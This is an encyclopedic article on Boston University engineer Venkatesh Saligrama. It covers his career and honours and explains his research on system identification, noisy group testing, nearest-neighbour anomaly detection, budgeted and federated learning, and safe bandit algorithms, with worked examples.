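# Venkatesh Saligrama: career, research and public views on AI

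## Education, appointments and honours

Venkatesh Saligrama is a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Boston University, where he has worked since 2001. He became known among engineers for his work on detection and estimation, which involve deciding from noisy data whether something is present and inferring the value of an unknown quantity. Readers outside engineering are more likely to know him as a co-author of a 2016 paper on gender stereotypes in word embeddings, which assign each word a list of numbers so that words used in similar ways have similar lists.

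Saligrama has worked in control theory, statistical signal processing and machine learning. Control theory is the mathematics of steering a system, such as an aircraft or a chemical plant, by measuring what it does and adjusting its inputs. Statistical signal processing extracts information from noisy measurements such as radar echoes. Machine learning fits programs to examples, so that nobody has to write the rules by hand. All three fields use probability and optimisation, and a researcher trained in one can read papers in the others without retraining.

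### From Madras to Boston

Saligrama earned his bachelor's degree at the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras and his master's and doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), according to Boston University's *Venkatesh Saligrama, PhD*. His 1997 doctorate is in mechanical engineering, though he now works on machine learning. Mechanical engineers have long studied control theory, which applies to anything that moves, flows or heats up, and his adviser, Munther Dahleh, was a control theorist. His thesis, Venkatesh (1997), *System-identification for complex-systems*, is about building a mathematical model of a system from records of its inputs and noisy outputs.

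MIT's library catalogues his doctoral thesis under the name Saligrama Ramaswamy Venkatesh. He was still publishing under the surname Venkatesh four years later, when *On system identification of complex systems from finite data* (Venkatesh and Dahleh, 2001) set out a principle for choosing a simple model of a system too complex for any simple model to match. The Office of Naval Research, which funded him soon afterwards, called him Venkatesh R. Saligrama. A search under only his present surname will miss the doctorate and at least the 2001 paper.

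Saligrama's career from 1997 to 2001 is poorly documented. The paper with Dahleh, published in February 2001, gives MIT's Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems as its address, but that is weak evidence of where he was working at the time, since journal papers can take years to reach print and often keep the address where the authors did the work. The biography he supplied for *Sequential Optimization for Efficient High-Quality Object Proposal Generation* (2015) goes straight from his MIT doctorate to Boston University, and his faculty entry in Boston University's *Annual Report* for 2005–06 lists no earlier employer.

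The record is firmer from 2001, when he joined Boston University's Department of Electrical and Computer Engineering. He was an assistant professor in August 2005, when the university's news service reported one of his awards. By the following May, when he chaired a National Science Foundation workshop on sensor networks, he was an associate professor, according to the speaker list in Boston University's *National Science Foundation (NSF) Workshop on Distributed Sensing Systems* (2006). He was therefore promoted during the 2005–06 academic year. At most American universities, that promotion brings tenure. He also edited *Networked Sensing Information and Control* (2007), a twelve-chapter book on sensor networks, and has since become a full professor.

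The research interests he and his department have listed over the years show his move towards machine learning. The 2005–06 entry lists information and control theory, statistical signal processing, and applications to sensor networks, but not machine learning. The 2015 biography lists machine learning second, after statistical signal processing, and no longer includes control theory. The university's current description begins with machine learning and then lists particular problems: learning with limited resources, learning with limited supervision, AI and society, and learning on graphs and networks.

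### Present posts

His main appointment is still in electrical and computer engineering. His entry at Boston University's College of Engineering, *Venkatesh Saligrama, PhD*, also lists an appointment in systems engineering. A longer university profile, *Venkatesh Saligrama*, adds an affiliated professorship in computer science, a Data Science Faculty Fellowship and founding membership of the Faculty of Computing and Data Sciences, the university's interdisciplinary data science unit. On his home page, *Venkatesh Saligrama*, he describes the computer science post as held "by courtesy", the usual American phrase for a title in a second department that leaves the professor's salary and main duties in the first.

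Boston University also lists him among the leaders of its Focused Research Programs for the 2027 fiscal year. The university's Hariri Institute gives seed money to interdisciplinary teams through these programs and announced the latest round in June 2026.

He has also been an Amazon Scholar, a title the company gives to academics who work for it part-time while keeping their university jobs. An undated profile from Boston University's Faculty of Computing and Data Sciences, *Venkatesh Saligrama*, lists the role and mentions a 2024 conference, so he probably still held it that year or later. His other university profiles omit the role, and it may have ended since.

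### The early-career awards

Saligrama won three American awards for young researchers within a few years of arriving in Boston. The first came from the Office of Naval Research, which funds basic science for the US Navy. Its Young Investigator Program was open to university faculty who had finished a doctorate in the preceding five years, so Saligrama, who finished his in 1997, only just qualified for the 2002 round. According to the office's *ONR Announces Young Investigator Program Awards* (2003), it chose 26 people from 260 proposals and paid their institutions up to $100,000 a year for three years. It judged applicants on their past achievements, their proposals and the strength of their universities' support. Saligrama's project was to work out how a scattered network of autonomous sensors could communicate and process signals together to supply information in real time. The Navy was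 interested in controlling groups of autonomous vehicles.

The release is dated February 2003, but MIT News' *ONR awards grants to three* covered the same round in April 2002, so 2002 is the right year for the award.

Saligrama was one of the 2002 recipients of the Presidential Early Career Award for Scientists and Engineers. The president's science adviser presented awards to 57 people at the White House on 4 May 2004, according to the National Science Foundation's *President Bush Names 20 Promising, Young Scientists and Engineers to Receive Awards* (2004). The department's annual report lists Saligrama's award under 2003, while BU Today's *Saligrama honored with Presidential Early Career Award* (2005) reported it in August 2005 and described it as the country's highest honour for people starting an independent research career. Federal agencies nominate researchers whose work shows most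 promise for the agency's own mission, and the Department of Defense nominated Saligrama. The annual report lists the award as an "ONR Presidential Early Career Award", which suggests that the nomination came from the Navy office already paying for his sensor research.

In 2005 he received a CAREER award, which is both an honour and a research grant, from the National Science Foundation. The foundation described the awards that year as its most prestigious for early-career "teacher-scholars", meant for those most likely to become academic leaders, according to *Another CAREER Award, to Cetintemel* (Tarbox, 2005), an announcement about a computer scientist at Brown University.

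The 2005–06 annual report gives a rough indication of how rare these awards were. Among the department's own and affiliated faculty, fifteen had a CAREER award or its predecessor, three had been Navy Young Investigators, and only Saligrama had the Presidential award.

### Fellowship and lectureship

Saligrama became a Fellow of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the largest professional body in his field, on 1 January 2019. Each year the IEEE gives this grade to at most one in a thousand of its voting members, and nominees must already be Senior Members. His citation, published in the IEEE Signal Processing Society's *46 SPS Members Elevated to Fellow* (2019), is for "contributions to distributed detection and estimation of structured signals".

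Boston University's profiles shorten this to detection and estimation theory, leaving out the most informative words. "Distributed" means the measurements are spread over many separate sensors, which have to combine their data over limited communication links. A structured signal has a known pattern that makes it easier to recover. The standard example is a sparse signal, a long list of numbers of which only a few are non-zero. The Fellowship therefore recognised work close to what the Navy had begun funding in 2002. When he received it, most of his students were already writing theses on machine learning.

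Saligrama came to machine learning from detection and estimation theory. Engineers in that tradition were working out how to detect radar targets in noise in the 1940s, well before machine learning was a field. Sheeley, in *Three ENG Professors Named IEEE Fellows*, the university's account of the election, therefore reversed the history by calling detection and estimation theory for structured signals "a subfield of machine learning". Sheeley more usefully described Saligrama's newer work, which is about how to train a predictor with few or no labelled examples.

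The IEEE Signal Processing Society then made him a Distinguished Lecturer for a two-year term, 2021–22. The society picks five lecturers a year to travel and give talks to its local chapters, and it helps the chapters with the expense of hosting them. *Professor Venkatesh Saligrama Named 2021 IEEE Distinguished Lecturer*, by Edmonds, notes that two of his departmental colleagues, Janusz Konrad and Vivek Goyal, had held the post before him. According to the society's account of the programme, committees, editorial boards and chapters nominate candidates, the awards board vets them and the governors make the final choice. The lectureship therefore shows that people in signal processing think others in the field should hear him, though it carries less weight than the Fellowship.

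### Editing and conference work

Saligrama has been an associate editor of *IEEE Transactions on Information Theory* and *IEEE Transactions on Signal Processing*. Associate editors find reviewers for the submissions assigned to them and recommend a decision based on the reviews. He also chaired the Signal Processing Society's special interest group on big data and, according to Edmonds, served on the Information Theory Society's awards board.

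Saligrama was almost certainly an area chair at NeurIPS 2023, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, although the profile that calls him an Amazon Scholar lists him as chair of the conference. The longer university profile and Edmonds both list him as an area chair for NeurIPS, ICML and COLT. An area chair oversees the reviewing of a batch of papers and recommends which to accept. A conference the size of NeurIPS needs hundreds of area chairs, while only a handful of people run the whole event. The Amazon Scholar profile also lists him as chair of the IEEE's 2024 workshop on Machine Learning for Signal Processing. There is less reason to doubt that title, because the workshop is far smaller and close to his specialism.

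He had been a featured speaker at the same workshop in 2015. Edmonds lists two earlier invitations of this kind, to the Northeast Control Conference in 2006 and a Homeland Security Summit in 2009.

### Students and postdocs

On the *People* page of his laboratory's website, Saligrama lists 18 people who completed doctorates with him between 2008 and 2024. Fourteen work at companies. Tolga Bolukbasi (2018), the first author of the word-embedding paper, went to Google DeepMind, Feng Nan (2018) and Pengkai Zhu (2021) to Amazon, Cem Aksoylar (2017) to Microsoft and Jing Qian (2014) to Meta. Kirill Trapeznikov (2013) and Greg Castanon (2016) joined Systems & Technology Research, and Erhan Ermis (2010) founded a company.

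Only two of the 18 are listed as professors, Shuchin Aeron at Tufts University and George Atia at the University of Central Florida. They were the earliest to finish, both in 2008. Aeron's thesis was on sensing sparse phenomena efficiently and Atia's was on wireless communication. Later students wrote mostly on video, anomaly detection and machine learning, and graduated in a decade when technology companies were hiring many people with that training.

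Four of Saligrama's five former postdocs are in academic research: Ziming Zhang at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, Manjesh Hanawal at the Indian Institute of Technology in Bombay, Mohammad Rohban at Sharif University in Tehran and Mohamed Elgharib at the Max Planck Institute. The fifth, Joe Wang, is at Amazon.

Saligrama maintains the list himself, and not every entry is up to date. It includes Aditya Gangrade, who received his doctorate in 2021, twice: among the alumni as a postdoc at Carnegie Mellon University, and as a research scientist back in the Boston group. There he works on safe bandits, which are repeated-choice problems where the learner must respect constraints it does not know at the start. Hadi Daneshmand, a postdoc in the group, studies in-context learning, a trained model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input without changing its weights.

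## Estimating and detecting from few noisy measurements

Much of Saligrama's early work fits the wording of his IEEE Fellow citation, although the citation names no papers. In these problems, an engineer has a limited number of noisy measurements and wants to work out how a machine behaves, which few items are faulty, or whether something unusual is happening in a crowd. The measurements alone are not enough, so Saligrama looked for structure in the problem that would make up for the missing data.

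### Models of systems that no simple model fits

Maximum likelihood, the usual method of system identification, picks the model in a given class that makes the recorded data most probable. It works well when the real system belongs to that class. Saligrama's doctoral work with Dahleh studied systems outside the model class. In *System identification of complex systems*, Venkatesh and Dahleh (1997) called a collection of systems complex if no model with finitely many parameters can approximate its members arbitrarily closely.

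For such systems they separated error caused by noise, which is unrelated to the input, from error caused by unmodelled dynamics, which depend entirely on the input. Unmodelled dynamics are the part of the system's behaviour that no model in the class can reproduce. More data reduces only the error from noise.

Suppose a system responds to a single unit pulse with the outputs 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, halving at each step. Engineers call this list its impulse response. The output at any moment is the latest input, plus 0.5 times the input before it, plus 0.25 times the one before that, and so on. The best model with only two terms uses 1 and 0.5. The missing terms, 0.25 + 0.125 + ..., add up to 0.5, so for inputs no larger than 1 the model's prediction can be wrong by up to 0.5. More measurements reduce the error from noise, typically by a factor of ten for every hundredfold increase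 in data, but even a million would not reduce the error from the missing terms.

The two errors mix. If the engineer holds the input constant at 1, the output settles at 2, and any two-term model whose coefficients add up to 2 fits perfectly. The right coefficients add up to 1.5, so the estimates include an extra 0.5 from the tail, which collecting more of the same data will never remove.

In their 2001 paper, Venkatesh and Dahleh therefore looked for the model that best approximates the real system, here the one with coefficients 1 and 0.5, even if another model fits the data better. Their algorithms first cancel the unmodelled part and then average out the noise. A simple version uses an input that flips between +1 and −1 in a pattern uncorrelated with delayed copies of itself. The engineer multiplies each output by the input at the same moment and averages the products. Contributions from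 older inputs cancel, leaving the first coefficient plus some noise, which shrinks as the record grows. Multiplying by the previous input gives the second coefficient in the same way. With a constant input, these contributions don't cancel, and the 1997 conference paper included a new definition of which inputs are rich enough.

Separating the errors matters most in robust control, where a controller must work for every system within a stated distance of the model. The designer needs the coefficients and a separate bound on how far the real system may differ from the model they define. Venkatesh and Dahleh proved that the estimates converge despite the unmodelled part, and gave a convergence rate for finite data.

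Twenty years later, Dahleh returned to the subject with two MIT colleagues, Sarkar and Rakhlin, in *Finite Time LTI System Identification* (2021). They credit the earlier paper with splitting the error into approximation and noise, but object that its analysis assumes a "good" parametrisation and gives no statistical guarantees for the parameters of the simpler model.

The halving example shows why the parametrisation matters. If the engineer had started with a class of models in which each output is a fixed fraction of the previous output plus the new input, a single number, 0.5, would have matched the system exactly, with no tail. The 2001 principle does not choose between the two classes and was never meant to, since the abstract defines identification as finding a model in a class chosen beforehand. So the objection identifies a question the paper left open, which is important for anybody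 who does not know which class to pick, but not an error.

The complaint about guarantees is harder to reconcile with an abstract that includes a finite-time rate of convergence. The two papers are probably concerned with guarantees for different things. The 2001 algorithms are for models whose coefficients enter linearly, like the two-term model above. Sarkar and colleagues bound the error in the matrices that describe a system's hidden internal state, with a stated probability, and use the data to choose the number of states in the model.

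Saligrama kept working on system identification after moving to Boston. *A convex analytic approach to system identification* (Saligrama, 2005) treated measurement errors as random and the gaps in the model as unknown but not random. He took his standard of convergence from machine-learning theory, where researchers often require averages to be accurate for all candidates at once. The paper, published in a control journal, was an early sign of his move toward machine learning.

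### Sensor networks

By then he was also working on sensor networks. The sensors cannot send every reading to one computer, so much of the research is about what each one should send. In 2006 Saligrama chaired a workshop that more than 140 people attended, and gave a talk there called "Distributed Detection of Localized Phenomena". Boston University's programme also lists talks by his colleague David Castañón on tracking moving objects with a network of sensors, and by Richard Baraniuk of Rice University on compressive sensing.

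In the same academic year, Saligrama, Thomas Little and Murat Alanyali received $500,000 to continue a project on connecting sensor systems, according to Boston University's annual report. His student Shuchin Aeron won a university prize for a poster on tracking targets without draining the network's energy. Saligrama's edited book on sensor networks also dates from this period.

A localised event produces a sparse signal, one whose entries are mostly close to zero. If a thousand sensors cover a site and something happens in one corner, only the few nearby sensors register it. Compressed sensing, Baraniuk's subject at the workshop, recovers such a signal from far fewer measurements than it has entries. Each measurement is a weighted sum of the entries. George Atia, another of Saligrama's students, worked with him on a version in which every measurement is a yes or a no.

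### Pooled tests as messages over a noisy channel

The yes-or-no version is group testing, which Robert Dorfman proposed in 1943, when the US Army was screening conscripts for syphilis. A laboratory can mix blood from many men and test the mixture once. A negative result means none of them is infected, and a positive result means at least one is.

Finding 10 defective items among 1,000 takes 1,000 tests if each item is tested separately. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 items from 1,000, and T yes-or-no tests can produce at most 2ᵀ different patterns of results. Giving every possible set its own pattern therefore requires at least 78 tests. Allowing occasional errors does not reduce this number much. *Group Testing*, a survey of the field by Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett (2019), shows that the chance of success is at most 2ᵀ divided by the number of possible sets. With 70 tests,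 no method could find the right 10 items more than about once in 220 attempts.

Counting gives the minimum number of tests, but it does not show how to fill the pools or how many more tests are needed when some results are wrong. In *Boolean Compressed Sensing and Noisy Group Testing* (2009, published in a journal in 2012), Atia and Saligrama worked out how many more are needed by treating the tests as a communication channel. In Claude Shannon's theory of communication, a sender turns a message into a codeword, a noisy channel garbles it, and a receiver works out which message most probably produced what arrived. Here the message is the unknown set of defective items, and each item's codeword is a row of 1s and 0s recording which pools it is in. The channel merges the codewords of the defective items, with a 1 wherever any of them has a 1, and then introduces errors. The receiver has to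 identify the set from the test results alone.

Atia and Saligrama put each item into each pool with probability 1/K, where K is the number of defective items. With ten defective items among 1,000, a pool holds about 100 items and tests negative about 35% of the time.

They then had to deal with a difficulty that ordinary coding theory avoids. A wrong answer may overlap with the right one. A set with nine of the ten items correct produces results very like the true ones, but there are fewer than 10,000 such sets. Sets with all ten wrong are easier to reject and vastly more numerous. Atia and Saligrama therefore treated each number of mistakes, i, separately. They proved that, for a fixed number of defectives, the average chance of error goes to zero as the number of items N grows, provided that for every i from 1 to K

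T > (1 + ε) × log₂[C(N − K, i) × C(K, i)] / Iᵢ

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and ε is a small positive constant. The logarithm is the number of bits needed to tell apart all the sets with i mistakes. Iᵢ is the number of bits one test gives about i of the defectives when the others are already known. For 10 defectives in 1,000, with perfect tests and ε close to zero, the hardest case is i = 6, and the formula gives about 89 tests. The theorem concerns very large N, so 89 is only a guide at this size, but it is not far above the minimum of 78.

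They studied two kinds of noise. In the additive model, a test that should be negative comes back positive with probability q. In the dilution model, each defective item in a pool goes unnoticed with probability u, as when a little infected blood disappears in a lot of healthy blood. Up to a constant factor, these numbers of tests are enough:

| Noise | Small error on average | Small error for every possible set |
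|---|---|---|
| None | K log N | K² log N |
| Additive | K log N / (1 − q) | K² log N / (1 − q) |
| Dilution | K log N / (1 − u)² | K² log N / (1 − u)² |

Going from a thousand items to a million, with the same number of defectives, only doubles the number of tests. Guaranteeing success for the worst possible set requires more tests, because the number then grows with the square of the number of defectives. Atia and Saligrama showed that the square disappears if the laboratory can tolerate missing a small fraction of the defectives.

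Dilution increases the number of tests required more than additive noise (false alarms) does. At a noise level of 20%, additive noise raises the number by a factor of 1.25 and dilution by about 1.56. Negative results are the informative ones, since each clears a whole pool. The laboratory can still trust all of them under additive noise, because only dilution produces false negatives.

The proof decodes the test results by comparing every possible set, which is impractical because there are 2.6 × 10²³ of them in the example. The result establishes how many tests carry enough information but does not provide a fast algorithm. Saligrama also worked on finding one, in a 2012 conference paper with Chan, Jaggi and Agnihotri. *Sparse Signal Processing with Linear and Nonlinear Observations* (2013) extended the information-theoretic approach to sparse signals in general. It cites a correction that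 Atia, Saligrama and Cem Aksoylar wrote to the group-testing paper.

Aldridge and colleagues say that the return of group testing to information theory after Atia and Saligrama's paper inspired much of the work in their survey. They are not complete outsiders, since they thank both men for feedback on the first edition, but they trace the first formal link between group testing and information theory to Sobel and Groll, long before. Atia and Saligrama acknowledged that Russian researchers had independently taken a similar approach to noisy tests. The Russian work held the number of defectives fixed as the population grew, while Atia and Saligrama let both grow, which added a factor of log² K in the noise-free case.

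The noise-free problem is now largely settled. Coja-Oghlan and colleagues found the best possible rate, meaning the most information a test can yield on average, and showed that a computer can reach it in reasonable time. The second edition of the survey, dated May 2026, still reports gaps for noisy tests.

### Ranking how unusual a point is

In anomaly detection, unlike in group testing, the engineer doesn't know exactly what to look for. The engineer has only ordinary examples and none of the anomaly, which could be a failing machine or a car driving the wrong way.

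Zhao and Saligrama (2009), in *Anomaly Detection with Score functions based on Nearest Neighbor Graphs*, identify strange points by their lack of close neighbours. They measure the distance from each ordinary example, and from the new point, to its Kth nearest neighbour, where K is now a small number chosen by the user, such as 6. The new point's score is the share of ordinary examples whose distance is at least as large. If only four of 200 examples are at least as isolated as the new point, its score is 4/200, or 0.02. The user sets a threshold, say 0.05, and flags anything that scores below it.

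Earlier methods also used neighbour distances, but they compared the distance itself with a cut-off, and how large a distance is unusual depends on the data. Ranks are comparable across datasets. With enough data, the scores of ordinary points spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 5% of them fall below 0.05. The threshold is therefore also the false-alarm rate, and the user can choose it without having seen any anomalies.

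Zhao and Saligrama also proved that, as the data grow, the rule approaches the best possible one for a given false-alarm rate. The best rule draws the smallest region that holds, say, 95% of ordinary data and flags everything outside it. Drawing such a region is very hard when each point has hundreds of coordinates, and the ranking gives the same decisions without drawing one. The proof assumes that the density of ordinary data is smooth and, in the basic version, that anomalies are equally likely to appear anywhere in the space. An anomaly in the middle of the ordinary data will have many close neighbours, so the rule will miss it.

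In one experiment they took 109 ordinary points from a standard artificial banana-shaped data set and tested the rule on 108 other ordinary points and 183 anomalies. A threshold of 0.05 gave a false-alarm rate of 6%, and 0.08 gave 9%. With 108 ordinary test points, the gap between 5% and 6% is about one point, so the false-alarm rate stayed close to the threshold even on a small sample. The results changed little as K went from 2 to 12. They also compared the rule with a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the ordinary data. The support vector machine did worse, and they saw no natural way to choose its two settings from ordinary data alone.

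Surveillance video is harder because a clip contains so many numbers. A few seconds of a crowded path may include one cyclist among dozens of pedestrians, and in a comparison of whole clips, the ordinary variation among the pedestrians would hide the cyclist. In *Video Anomaly Detection Based on Local Statistical Aggregates*, Saligrama and Chen (2012) showed that if the anomaly is local, the best detection rule needs data only from small patches. They assumed that everything outside the affected patch looks normal, and that what happens in a patch depends directly only on its immediate surroundings. Under these assumptions, the rule can ignore the rest of the scene, and a modest amount of training video is enough.

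Their program cuts the video into small blocks of space and time and describes each with 11 numbers for how much of the block is moving, in which directions and how fast. It measures nearest-neighbour distances between each block and blocks from the same place in the training video, and adjusts for places where movement always varies a lot. The whole snippet gets the score of its most unusual block, and the program ranks that score against those of the training snippets, as Zhao and Saligrama ranked single points. Because one block determines the score, the program can also show where in the picture the anomaly is.

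Saligrama and Chen tested their method on footage of a crowded walkway from the University of California, San Diego, with 34 ordinary clips for training and 36 test clips in which cyclists, skaters and carts appear. They measured the area under the curve, a standard score that is 100% when a detector ranks every abnormal frame as more unusual than every ordinary one and 50% when it ranks frames at random. Their method reached 92.7%, against 86% for the best of the four earlier methods they compared. On staged scenes of crowds that suddenly start running, it scored 98.5%, slightly below a rival method's 99%.

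They changed the block size from one data set to the next, with small blocks for the walkway and much larger ones for footage of illegal U-turns. They recommended this as a way to use what the operator knows about the scene, so the figures apply to an operator who has a fair idea of how large the anomalies will be. The program also detects only motion, so it would miss a strange object that moves normally.

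Both detectors are slow because they have to search the stored examples for the neighbours of each new point or block. *Learning Efficient Anomaly Detectors from K-NN Graphs* (2015) avoids this search for new points. It uses neighbour distances only during training, to put pairs of examples in order, and then fits a function that reproduces the ordering. New points go straight into that function. By that time Saligrama was also studying the resources needed to make a prediction as a separate problem.

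## Learning under limits on cost, communication and safety

On his home page, Saligrama groups budgeted learning and federated training under the heading "Resource Constrained Learning". In a textbook machine-learning problem, the only goal is accurate prediction. In budgeted learning, a budget also limits the measurements used to make predictions, and in federated training, devices train a shared model over slow connections. His more recent work on bandit problems adds limits on harm.

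### Paying for each measurement

Doctors rarely order every available test for every patient. Budgeted learning applies the same economy to prediction, by training a predictor to minimise

average prediction error + λ × average cost of measurements

where λ converts cost into errors. In 2013 Kirill Trapeznikov and Saligrama proposed a multi-stage classifier for this problem. At each stage the classifier either gives its answer or pays for the next measurement and passes the case on.

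Suppose a first test costs 1 and a second costs 10. If 70% of patients stop after the first, the mean cost per patient is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 11 = 4, compared with 11 if everyone gets both. With λ = 0.01, the second test adds 0.1 to the objective, so it is worth giving only when it lowers a patient's chance of a wrong diagnosis by more than 10 percentage points.

Bolukbasi, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive Neural Networks for Efficient Inference*, applied the idea to image recognition, where running a large neural network takes a lot of computation. They used three existing networks, listed here from least to most computation: AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. AlexNet processes every image. A small decision rule then either accepts AlexNet's answer or sends the image to GoogLeNet or directly to ResNet-50.

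The rule has to choose before the larger network's answer is known. During training, all the answers are available, so Bolukbasi and colleagues could calculate for each image whether the time saved by stopping outweighed any error it caused, and by how much. They trained the rule to predict the better choice, giving more weight to images where the difference between the choices was larger. They trained the last rule first and worked backwards, because the value of continuing depends on how the later rules decide.

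Their objective penalized an error from stopping early only if the larger network would have got the image right. They tested the system on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and counted an answer as correct if the right label was among a network's five best guesses. All three networks were right on 77% of the images and all three were wrong on 5%, so using a network larger than AlexNet made no difference to accuracy on those 82%.

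The full system ran 2.8 times as fast as ResNet-50 alone with a loss of one percentage point in accuracy, and 1.9 times as fast with no loss. A second scheme, which let images leave a single network before its last layer, gained only 8–9% in speed with the same one-point loss. Within one network, accuracy rises fairly steadily with computing time. Moving from a small network to a large one adds far more computing time for each point of accuracy gained, so avoiding the large one saves more time.

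These figures come from networks that engineers replaced long ago. They also slightly understate the method's performance, because Bolukbasi and colleagues trained the decision rule on the same images as the networks. The large networks make almost no errors on images they have already seen, so the rule learned to use them too often. Engineers have used such methods less than compression, which shrinks a network once for all inputs. *Adaptive Inference* (2024) attributes this to ad hoc designs and the lack of a general way to work out how much a task could gain.

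### Training without pooling data

In federated learning, devices such as phones train a shared model without pooling their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to some of the devices, each device improves it on its own data, and the server averages the results. Doing more work on the device saves transmissions, but each device then moves towards the model that best fits its own data, and the average of those models is generally not the best one overall. Suppose a model has one number, θ, and the errors on two devices are θ² and 3(θ − 4)². These errors are smallest at 0 and 4, which average 2, but the total error is smallest at 3. The slopes of the two error curves at 3 are +6 and −6, which cancel in the total but leave neither device's curve flat. *Federated Learning Based on Dynamic Regularization* (Acar, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) therefore changes what each device minimises,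 by subtracting the device's most recent slope and adding a penalty for moving far from the server's model. In the example, once the devices have the right slopes, both corrected curves are flat at 3, so both devices stay there. On a standard set of small photographs, spread unevenly over the devices, the method reached 80.7% accuracy with 27% of the transmissions that plain averaging needed.

### Safe bandits

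In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses an action and sees only that action's outcome. A doctor choosing among new drugs for a series of patients faces this problem, because the doctor can learn about a drug only by giving it to someone. In a safe bandit problem, the doctor must also keep side effects within a limit without knowing beforehand which drugs exceed it.

"Safe" here means meeting constraints that someone has chosen beforehand. The learner must be able to measure how close each action comes to breaking them. This is much narrower than the safety of advanced AI, which includes harms that nobody has quantified.

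Earlier researchers had mostly either limited total harm over the whole run or required every action to be safe with high probability, as in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (2019). The second approach forces the learner to act conservatively and usually to start from an action already known to be safe.

Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk*, objected to limits on the total. Suppose one drug has a mean benefit of 0.5 and no risk, another has a benefit of 1 and a risk of 1, and the limit on risk is 0.2. A learner that only has to keep the average under the limit will give the dangerous drug to a fifth of the patients. Chen and colleagues instead add up, over all rounds, the larger of two numbers:

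- the mean reward of the best safe action minus that of the chosen action
- the mean risk of the chosen action minus the limit

They call the sum regret, the usual name for what a learner loses by not knowing the best action from the start. In the example, every patient who gets the dangerous drug adds 0.8 to the regret, however well the drug works.

Under their "doubly optimistic" rule, the learner uses the results so far to calculate the highest plausible reward and lowest plausible risk of each action. It discards actions whose lowest plausible risk is above the limit, then takes the remaining action with the highest plausible reward. As evidence builds up, the learner chooses poor actions less often.

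The learner can take a long time to discard an unsafe drug. Suppose a drug harms 30% of patients and the limit is 20%. If three of the first ten patients are harmed, the paper's formula gives a lowest plausible risk of about 3%, which is below the limit, so the learner keeps the drug. If the observed rate remains at 30%, the learner discards it after roughly 400 uses. The learner would stop using a less effective drug sooner.

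Chen and colleagues proved that both the regret and the expected number of unsafe choices grow only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. That logarithm doubles between a thousand rounds and a million. No method can do much better in the long run. But the learner still makes some unsafe choices, and it uses an unsafe drug more often the closer that drug's risk is to the limit. Halving the amount by which the risk exceeds the limit roughly quadruples the number of uses, though each use then carries half the excess risk.

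### Mixtures and doses

Doctors can also vary doses and combine drugs, which gives them infinitely many actions. In the linear version of the problem, an action a is a list of d numbers, such as the doses of d drugs. Its mean reward is θ·a, a weighted sum of the doses, and it must satisfy m constraints of the form φᵢ·a ≤ αᵢ. The learner knows the limits αᵢ but not the weights θ and φᵢ. Over T rounds, with a* the best action that meets the constraints,

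regret = Σ (θ·a* − θ·aₜ)₊

violation = Σ maxᵢ (φᵢ·aₜ − αᵢ)₊

where (z)₊ is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Very cautious actions in some rounds therefore cannot make up for reckless ones in others.

Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits*, proved that on some problems, with any method, either regret or violation must grow at least as fast as √T, where T is the number of rounds. The best action usually lies at the edge of the permitted region, and after t rounds the learner can locate that edge only to within about 1/√t. It therefore loses reward by staying inside the edge or breaks a constraint by crossing it. Over T rounds, errors of this size add up to about 2√T, or 200 when T is 10,000.

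The doubly optimistic rule's regret grows only as log² T, while its violation of the limit grows roughly as √T. Chen and colleagues argue that this trade-off is often worthwhile, since patients respond almost identically to a dose at the limit and one slightly over it, and engineers build in safety margins. If the user ignores violations smaller than a fixed tolerance, the total of the rest also grows only as log² T.

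A later version of this work, *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* (2024), uses a rule called DOSS, whose regret and violation are both at most about d√T. All these methods assume that at least one action meets the constraints. *Testing the Feasibility of Linear Programs with Bandit Feedback* (Gangrade, Saligrama and colleagues, 2024) shows how to check this assumption. The test looks for the action that has the most room to spare and stops once the evidence shows whether that room, Γ, is positive or negative. It takes about d²/Γ² samples, and any reliable test needs at least about d/Γ² on some problems. When there is plenty of room, this is much quicker than finding the best action. For example, an employer can soon establish that some workers meet a quality standard, because the best ones pass easily, but needs far longer to decide which borderline workers to hire.

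### Adding noise to save computation

DOSS has good guarantees but is impractical to run. In each round it must search every action that would be safe under at least one plausible set of weights, and the shape of this region makes it hard to search. The standard workaround for d doses and m constraints is to solve (2d)ᵐ⁺¹ simpler optimisation problems per round, which is about 3.6 trillion for nine doses and nine constraints.

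*Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade and Saligrama, 2025) avoids the search by using randomness. In Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, the learner adds random noise to its estimates and acts as if the noisy values were true. The noise makes it try actions it knows little about. Each round then requires only a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that ordinary software solves quickly.

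Unknown constraints are difficult to handle because the noise must make the best action look permitted as well as rewarding. If the reward and each of nine constraints had separate noise, with a one-in-four chance of being favourable, all ten would be favourable about once in a million rounds. Gangrade and Saligrama instead add one random vector to the reward weights and subtract the same vector from the weights of every constraint, so a single favourable draw helps with all ten.

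They call the method COLTS and give three versions. The table leaves out logarithmic factors. In it, "gap" is how much less reward a safe action gives than the best one, and "margin" is how far the safe action is inside the limits.

| Method | What the learner needs | Regret | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOSS | Some action meets the constraints | d√T | d√T |
| S-COLTS | A known action with room to spare | (1 + gap/margin) × √(d³T) | 0 |
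| E-COLTS | An action with room to spare, not necessarily known | (1 + gap/margin) × √(d³T), for the most favourable such action | √(d³T) |
| R-COLTS | Some action meets the constraints | √(d³T) | √(d³T) |

S-COLTS finds a promising action and then moves it towards the known safe one until it satisfies the constraints even under a cautious estimate. E-COLTS sets some rounds aside for exploration. R-COLTS draws the noise several times in each round and uses the most promising draw. All the guarantees hold with high probability. These methods are more practical to compute than DOSS, but their bounds are larger by a factor of √d, which is 3 for nine doses. If the known safe action earns 0.5 less than the best one and has a safety margin of 0.1, the bound for S-COLTS is multiplied by 6.

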